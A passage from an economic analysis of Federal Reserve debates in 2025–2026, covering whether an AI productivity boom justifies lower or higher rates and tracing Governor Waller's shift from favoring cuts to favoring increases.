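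Warsh is right that official data can come too late. If the FOMC had waited in 1996 for productivity growth to show up in the statistics, it would probably have raised rates unnecessarily. But in the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, Musalem says he wants clear evidence that productivity is bringing inflation down before he changes his position. That standard would have put him on the losing side of the FOMC's debate in 1996.

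Goolsbee first replied that Warsh was asking the wrong question. He told reporters in February 2026 that the argument in the 1990s was that the Fed might not have to raise rates yet, and that nobody was proposing high productivity growth as a reason to cut them. The record supports him, and Furman (2026) makes a similar complaint in *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation*, arguing that Greenspan did spot the productivity acceleration before most people but that the rest of the legend departs from history.

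His second reply was about expectations. Goolsbee distinguishes a boom that takes people by surprise, as in 1995, from one they already expect, as in 1999. According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), he thinks a surprise boom may justify lower rates, but that during an expected one the Fed should be alert to inflation and more open to raising rates.

The same technology may hold prices down or push them up, depending on whether output or spending rises first. If an unexpected technology raises output by 2 percent this year and households have not yet adjusted their spending, firms have goods left over and hold prices down. If instead everybody expects output to be 10 percent higher in five years, and households and firms increase their spending by 2 percent today, prices rise because output has not yet changed.

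AI in 2026 looks much more like the second. Axios judged that an AI productivity surge was more widely taken for granted among business leaders than the 1990s boom ever was, and that investment and asset prices already reflected it. Goolsbee pointed to data centers that had left Cedar Rapids, Iowa, short of heating and cooling technicians, and to competition for resources that was driving up farmland prices. In his *Remarks at the Hoover Institution Monetary Policy Conference 2026*, he also recalled arguing a year and a half earlier that productivity growth had risen and that technology and AI looked like the cause.

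A widely expected boom can still be bigger than people expected, and the unexpected part would lower inflation. Paulson noticed that private forecasters gave very similar estimates of the long-run policy rate, although their productivity forecasts varied a lot. Investors may not have fully considered the possibility of a much larger boom, or of a disappointing one. Warsh's case would be stronger if he showed that AI is exceeding what investors have already priced in.

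Greenspan also faced easier conditions. PCE inflation was around 2 percent or below, although the consumer price index, which the FOMC then followed, was rising at about 3 percent. China's opening to trade helped keep goods cheap, whereas tariffs were raising their prices in 2026. Paulson argued that the Fed's defeat of inflation in the 1980s had led people to trust it to act if inflation returned, which gave it room to wait. She thought that trust might now be a little more fragile because inflation had been above target for so long.

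Interest rates were also higher in the 1990s. The real policy rate was around 3 percent in 1997, compared with about 0.3 percent in the autumn of 2026, when the policy rate was just under 4 percent and the latest PCE inflation was 3.6 percent. The St. Louis Fed cautions that the neutral rate was probably higher in the 1990s, so the difference in how much policy restrained the economy is smaller than the difference in real rates. But even if the neutral rate has fallen by two percentage points since then, policy was tighter under Greenspan.

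Goolsbee's first reply was less persuasive by late 2026. Almazora (2026) reported in *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* that investors were pricing in a possible rate increase in December, so the FOMC once again had to decide whether productivity was a reason to delay one. Paulson had already said in March that with inflation at 2 percent she would be comfortable waiting to see whether a surge in growth was inflationary, but that after years of inflation above target she would give more weight to the risk of overheating.

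### Waller and the 1990s

Waller does not appear to have joined this argument. He has cited the 1990s to praise American openness to the internet, but not as a guide to interest rates. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he mentioned Greenspan only to explain the tradition of unanimous votes and to recall that George Bush had blamed his election loss on Greenspan. Waller called himself an "AI optimist" in *2026 Kaserman Memorial Lecture featuring Dr. Christopher J. Waller* (2026), but the historical comparison he discussed there was with the oil shocks of the 1970s.

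This sets him apart from Warsh, who shares his optimism about the technology. In December 2025, when both were candidates to chair the Fed, investingLive (2025) observed that the other candidates argued for rate cuts because of productivity, while Waller argued for them because the economy was weak. His argument therefore did not depend on the Greenspan precedent, and he could later stop supporting cuts without changing his view of AI.

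The late 1990s do not fit Waller's theory of r* well. The federal government ran surpluses from 1998 to 2001 and was paying down its debt, while foreign governments were building up reserves after the Asian financial crisis. According to Waller's theory, both should have pushed the safe rate down. Yet the yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasuries rose from about 3.5 percent in early 1997 to more than 4 percent in early 2000. The Fed's rate increases explain some of this, and the securities were new and thinly traded, but investors' hopes for the new economy are the most likely explanation for the rest. In 2026, by contrast, deficits of around 6 percent of GDP are adding to the supply of Treasuries, so Waller's theory and the textbook both suggest that r* is more likely to rise than to fall.

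## Deciding the rate: Waller's case for cuts in 2025 and for increases in 2026

In 2025 Waller argued for lower interest rates because he thought that hiring was weakening and that tariffs were raising inflation only temporarily. AI played a small part in his argument, as a threat to jobs rather than a source of productivity.

### The case for cuts

In July 2025 the policy rate was 4.25 to 4.5 percent, and most FOMC members wanted to see how President Trump's tariffs would affect inflation before changing the rate. Waller thought waiting was riskier than cutting, and explained why in *The Case for Cutting Now* (Waller, 2025), a speech in New York.

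Waller expected tariffs to raise prices only once. He assumed that consumers would pay about a third of the cost and that foreign suppliers and American importers would split the rest. A permanent 10 percent tariff would then add 0.3 percentage points to PCE inflation that year, and the effect would fade over the next year or so. He wanted the FOMC to disregard this effect when setting interest rates, as long as people did not come to expect higher inflation.

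Waller subtracted Fed staff estimates of the tariff effect from inflation and found that the rest, which he calls underlying inflation, was close to 2 percent. Unemployment was 4.1 percent, near its long-run level, and growth was only about 1 percent. He reasoned that the policy rate should be near neutral in such an economy. The median FOMC member put neutral at 3 percent, and the actual rate was 1.25 to 1.5 percentage points higher.

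Waller considered a rate cut urgent because private hiring was weak. Employers had added 147,000 jobs in June, but half were in state and local government, and he expected later revisions to bring private hiring close to zero. Most of his colleagues still described the labor market as solid, as Capurro (2025) reported in *Waller says Fed should cut rates now with labor market on edge*.

The FOMC left the rate unchanged at the end of July. Kitco (2025) reported that Waller and another governor, Michelle Bowman, dissented. Waller wanted to cut it by 25 basis points. In his *Statement by Governor Christopher J. Waller* (2025), released on August 1, he called the wait-and-see approach "overly cautious" and warned that labor markets often turn fast. The same day, government statisticians lowered their estimate of second-quarter job growth from 150,000 a month to 64,000.

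Some economists blamed the low job numbers on low immigration, which leaves fewer new workers for the economy to absorb. In an August speech, *Let's Get On with It* (Waller, 2025), Waller replied that employment had probably shrunk since the spring, and that he had never heard anyone say the economy needed a negative number of new jobs. In November, he argued in *The case for continuing rate cuts* (Waller, 2025) that wages, job openings and resignations should be rising if workers were getting scarce, and under downward pressure if employers wanted fewer workers. He saw no sign that any of them were rising and concluded that weak demand was the main problem.

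He was more cautious in October, in *Cutting rates in the face of conflicting data* (Waller, 2025). Forecasts of third-quarter growth ranged from 2.5 percent to almost 4 percent, which did not fit an economy that was barely creating jobs. Waller favored another quarter-point cut that month, but wanted to see whether growth would slow or hiring would recover before cutting further. If hiring recovered, policy was probably less restrictive than he had thought, and cuts should slow. If hiring kept weakening and inflation stayed under control, the FOMC should keep cutting until it reached neutral, which he judged to be 100 to 125 basis points lower.

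The weakest step in Waller's argument concerns underlying inflation. PCE inflation was 2.7 percent in August 2025. By Waller's rule of thumb, tariffs would have had to rise by more than 20 percentage points to account for all of the excess over 2 percent, and most estimates of the actual increase were lower. Either consumers were paying more than a third of the cost of the tariffs, or underlying inflation was noticeably above 2 percent. In an interview on the day of the October speech, Waller estimated inflation at around 2.5 percent, according to notes by investingLive.

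### What AI contributed

Waller did not mention AI in his July speech or his dissent. In August he reported that uncertainty over how to use AI was freezing some entry-level hiring. By October he called AI a short-term risk for the labor market. In his AI speech he had cited the Stanford study's 13 percent figure and retailers' job cuts, and a day later he added that Walmart planned to keep its headcount flat for three years while its sales grew.

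Waller didn't count these job losses as another reason to cut rates, because he thinks interest rates can address a cyclical fall in the demand for labor but not a structural one.

Suppose a retailer employs 1,000 people in its call centers. If it lays off 100 of them because sales have fallen, a lower interest rate can help by encouraging customers to borrow and spend more. They then make more calls, and the retailer hires again. But if it lays off 300 because software answers the calls more cheaply, higher sales won't bring those jobs back, since the software can take the extra calls too.

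At the Council on Foreign Relations, Waller said that in a structural change, the demand for labor might drop once and then grow at its old pace, or drop and then grow more slowly. He said he could do nothing about the slower growth, and that cutting the policy rate by 50 basis points would not overcome a sharp structural drop. Lisa Cook, another governor, warned in February 2026 that rate cuts might fail to fix unemployment caused by AI and could raise inflation, according to Longport's *Monetary policy may not be able to address the unemployment wave*.

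The two kinds of job loss affect each other. The 300 people who lost their jobs to software spend less, so nearby restaurants and shops lose sales, which is a cyclical loss. Those 300 people also find new work faster when other employers are hiring. Waller is confident that new jobs will come, and told a Boston Fed conference in February 2026 that he was not a "doom and gloomer" about AI, as Derby reported for Reuters. Interest rates cannot restore the old jobs, but if he is right, they can still affect how long people wait for new ones.

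Waller's November test cannot distinguish a cyclical fall in labor demand from a structural one either. A retailer wants fewer workers whether it has lost customers or automated its call center, so wages, openings and resignations weaken in both cases. The test is a good answer to people who blamed the slowdown in hiring on immigration. But if AI had caused most of the slowdown, rate cuts would have been the wrong remedy by Waller's own account.

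AI probably explains only a small part of the fall in monthly job growth from 111,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 22,000 in August, unless its effect grew sharply that year. If young workers in the most exposed occupations held 2 percent (a guess) of the roughly 160 million American jobs, and employers eliminated 13 percent of those positions without adding any elsewhere, the loss would be about 416,000 jobs, or 13,000 a month over the nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. Waller also thought the effect was marginal, and pointed out that small firms were using AI much less than large ones.

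Productivity mattered even less to Waller's 2025 case, and no step of his argument depended on gains from AI. In a footnote to the October speech, he wrote that it seemed too soon for AI to have raised productivity significantly across the economy. In the July speech's only sentence on productivity, he predicted inflation of around 2 percent based on slower wage growth and "solid rates of productivity growth," by which he meant ordinary growth rather than gains from AI.

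An AI productivity boom might even have weakened the case for cuts. Some people thought output was growing without much hiring because workers had become more productive. If so, slow hiring was not a symptom of weak demand, and the neutral rate might have risen. Waller rejected this explanation in the same footnote, repeating his view that such technology makes firms want more workers. That may be true over decades, but a firm can also use the technology to fill this year's orders without hiring. In the same speech, Waller cited Walmart's plan to do something very similar.

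### The turn toward increases

The FOMC cut rates three times in late 2025, to a range of 3.5 to 3.75 percent. In January 2026 Waller dissented in favor of a fourth cut. He expected revised data to show that the economy had created almost no jobs in 2025, or "Zero. Zip. Nada," as he wrote in his second *Statement by Governor Christopher J. Waller* (2026). Ten months later he was considering a half-point increase.

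| Date in 2026 | Position on the policy rate | Main reasons | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 | Cut by 25 basis points (dissent) | Almost no job growth in 2025; inflation near 2 percent without tariffs | Not mentioned |
| February 23 | Hold or cut in March, "close to a coin flip" | One strong jobs report after a very weak year | Data centers account for most growth in business investment |
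| April 17 | Cautious about cuts now, more inclined to cut later in the year | War with Iran raises energy prices; hiring still fragile | Data centers support growth |
| May 22 | Hold; next move as likely up as down | Repeated price shocks; labor market stable | Investment supports growth |
| July 13 | Hold, or raise if core inflation stays high | Core inflation at 3.4 percent; employment near its maximum | One of three sources of price pressure |
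| September 3 | Hold if inflation keeps slowing, otherwise consider an increase | Core inflation falling but still too high | Supports growth; may raise technology prices |
| September 16 | FOMC raises the range to 3.75 to 4 percent | Core consumer prices up about 0.3 percent in August | – |
| October 28 | Hold (with the majority) | Markets already expect increases | Investment raises demand before productivity |
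| November | Raise by 25 or 50 basis points in December | Inflation too high; the Fed's credibility at risk | Price pressure unlikely to fade soon |

Waller first moved away from cuts because employers added 130,000 jobs in January 2026, far more than forecasters expected. In *Labor market data* (Waller, 2026) he welcomed the number but did not trust it, since health care and social assistance accounted for nearly all of the increase and private surveys showed much weaker hiring. Then the war with Iran began on February 28 and raised energy prices. By May he wanted the FOMC to make clear that its next move was as likely to be an increase as a cut, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waller Sees Even Odds for Rate Hike or Cut* (2026).

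In July Waller noted that core inflation had started to rise in January, before the war. He said that with employment close to its maximum, any serious policy rule called for higher rates when inflation was well above target. The Fed, he said, could not just stare sternly at inflation "until it melts before our withering gaze". He still hoped that inflation would fall without a rate increase.

AI's role in Waller's reasoning had changed by then. In 2025 he had mentioned it as a risk to employment. In 2026 the AI buildout was supporting growth, which made a weak economy less of a worry, and raising the price of electronics. Both effects favored higher rates, though he never said they were decisive.

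### Did his rule change, or the data?

A central banker's "reaction function" is his rule for responding to economic data. In September Waller compared his own to a baseball umpire's strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to be called a strike. The players don't need the zone to be perfect, but they need to know roughly where it is and that it won't move much from one pitch to the next. He said he would support holding the rate steady if inflation kept improving in August and would consider an increase if inflation came in high. He stressed that these were conditions, not promises.

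Whether his strike zone moved between 2025 and 2026 is easier to judge with a formula. Waller has not published one, but a simple version of the Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor, will do:

policy rate = 3 + 1.5 × (underlying inflation − 2)

The 3 in the formula is the neutral policy rate, and the formula leaves out employment. In October 2025 core inflation was 2.9 percent, but Waller put underlying inflation close to 2 percent, for which the rule gives a policy rate of about 3 percent. The actual rate was just over 4 percent, so the rule implied cuts, which Waller wanted. In July 2026 core inflation was 3.4 percent, and he no longer subtracted anything for tariffs. The rule then gives 5.1 percent, well above the actual rate, which is consistent with his openness to increases.

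The same rule can therefore produce both positions. But measured core inflation rose by only half a point, which accounts for 0.75 points of the 2.1-point difference. The rest comes from Waller's decision to stop subtracting tariffs. If he had subtracted nothing in October 2025, the rule would have given 4.35 percent, and he would have had no case for a cut on inflation grounds.

He had a good reason to stop. In August 2025 he had predicted that the monthly effects of tariffs would be gone by early 2026. If underlying inflation had stayed near 2 percent, core inflation should then have started to fall, but it rose. New pressure from energy and computer chips may have replaced the tariff effects as they faded, so his 2025 estimate could still have been right. But in that case he could have subtracted the new shocks too and again put underlying inflation at 2 percent.

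Waller had become less willing to look through price shocks. In his April lecture, *One transitory shock after another* (Waller, 2026), he said that looking through each shock separately makes sense, but that a sequence of them can keep inflation high long enough for people to start expecting it. He had learned this from 2021 and 2022, when he at first looked through the price shocks of the pandemic.

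In May, according to Frankfurt School's *Outlook for the U.S. Economy and Monetary Policy* (2026), he used Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising a belief in the light of evidence, to explain why people have good reason to expect more price shocks after a series of them, even if each one may pass. In an example with invented numbers, people start out seeing a 10 percent chance that they live in an unstable world, where shocks hit one year in two rather than one year in ten. After a shock in one year they should raise that chance to 36 percent, and after another the next year to 74 percent. By this logic, the AI buildout could matter more than its small effect on prices suggests, because it added to the shocks from tariffs and oil, though Waller has not made that argument himself.

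His standard for a healthy labor market also changed. He had treated the revised figure of 64,000 jobs a month in the second quarter of 2025 as proof that the market was fragile, but in September 2026 he called the market satisfactory with 60,000 a month. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in both June 2025 and July 2026. He judged the later figure more favorably because he had accepted that, with so little immigration and so many retirements, the economy needed hardly any new jobs to keep unemployment steady. In October 2025 he had been "very skeptical" that the required number could be zero, but by April 2026 he thought it was probably close to zero. Net immigration had already collapsed in 2025, so some of the weakness that worried him that year was probably a shortage of new workers. Still, he was right that the first estimates of job growth in 2025 were far too high. Later revisions cut the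 average to about 10,000 a month.

By November Waller was also worried about whether people believed the Fed. He had voted to hold rates in October because markets already expected increases, and the timing matters little if the FOMC eventually delivers them. On a two-year loan, for example, delaying a quarter-point increase by seven weeks lowers the average policy rate over the life of the loan by less than 0.02 percentage points. But if the increases never come, market rates fall and the economy gets an unintended stimulus.

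He therefore leaned toward an increase of 25 basis points in December, but said that the FOMC should consider 50 if core consumer prices rose by about another 0.3 percent in October. Hoffman reported that consumer price inflation then came in above forecasts. On November 18 Waller said that the Fed probably needed the half-point increase unless it clearly signaled another increase for January, and that it might have to "shock people", according to Inquisitr's *Christopher Waller says Fed needs January signal or half-point hike* (2026). He feared that businesses were getting used to 3 percent inflation.

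The larger increase follows from the condition he had announced, but the request for a signal is harder to reconcile with what he said in September. He agreed with Warsh then that it was not the time for forward guidance, by which he means committing to a path for rates that hardly depends on new data. Clearly signaling in December that rates will rise in January would come close to such a commitment. The FOMC will decide on December 8 and 9, 2026, and futures prices in mid-November implied a quarter-point increase.

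### The charge of politics

Waller's call for cuts in the summer of 2025 matched what President Trump wanted. Real Estate News (2025) reported that Trump had been demanding lower rates while Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, defended keeping them unchanged. Waller was also a candidate for Powell's job. In October 2025 he said he had interviewed for it and had not spoken to the president.

That month the host of the Council on Foreign Relations event asked Waller about his 1991 paper on how governments pressure central banks by criticizing them in public. Waller joked that he hadn't expected to be a target himself. He said that people had accused him of being political when he warned about the labor market in June, but that the August 1 revisions had matched his prediction, which suggested that "maybe it was actually the right call".

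The revisions are good evidence that he read the labor market better than most of his colleagues. They are weaker evidence about his motives, since a person can make a correct forecast and also hope that it pleases the president. His position in October 2025, when he could have gone further, is more informative. He asked for a quarter-point cut while his fellow governor Stephen Miran, a Trump appointee, pressed for a more aggressive path, Reuters (2025) reported.

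His support for increases in 2026 also counts against the charge, but less than it seems to, because he could no longer get the job by the time he turned toward increases. Trump announced his choice of Warsh on January 30, the day Waller published his last dissent for a cut. But the strong jobs report and the war came soon afterward, and either would have given an economist who did not want the job a reason to reconsider.
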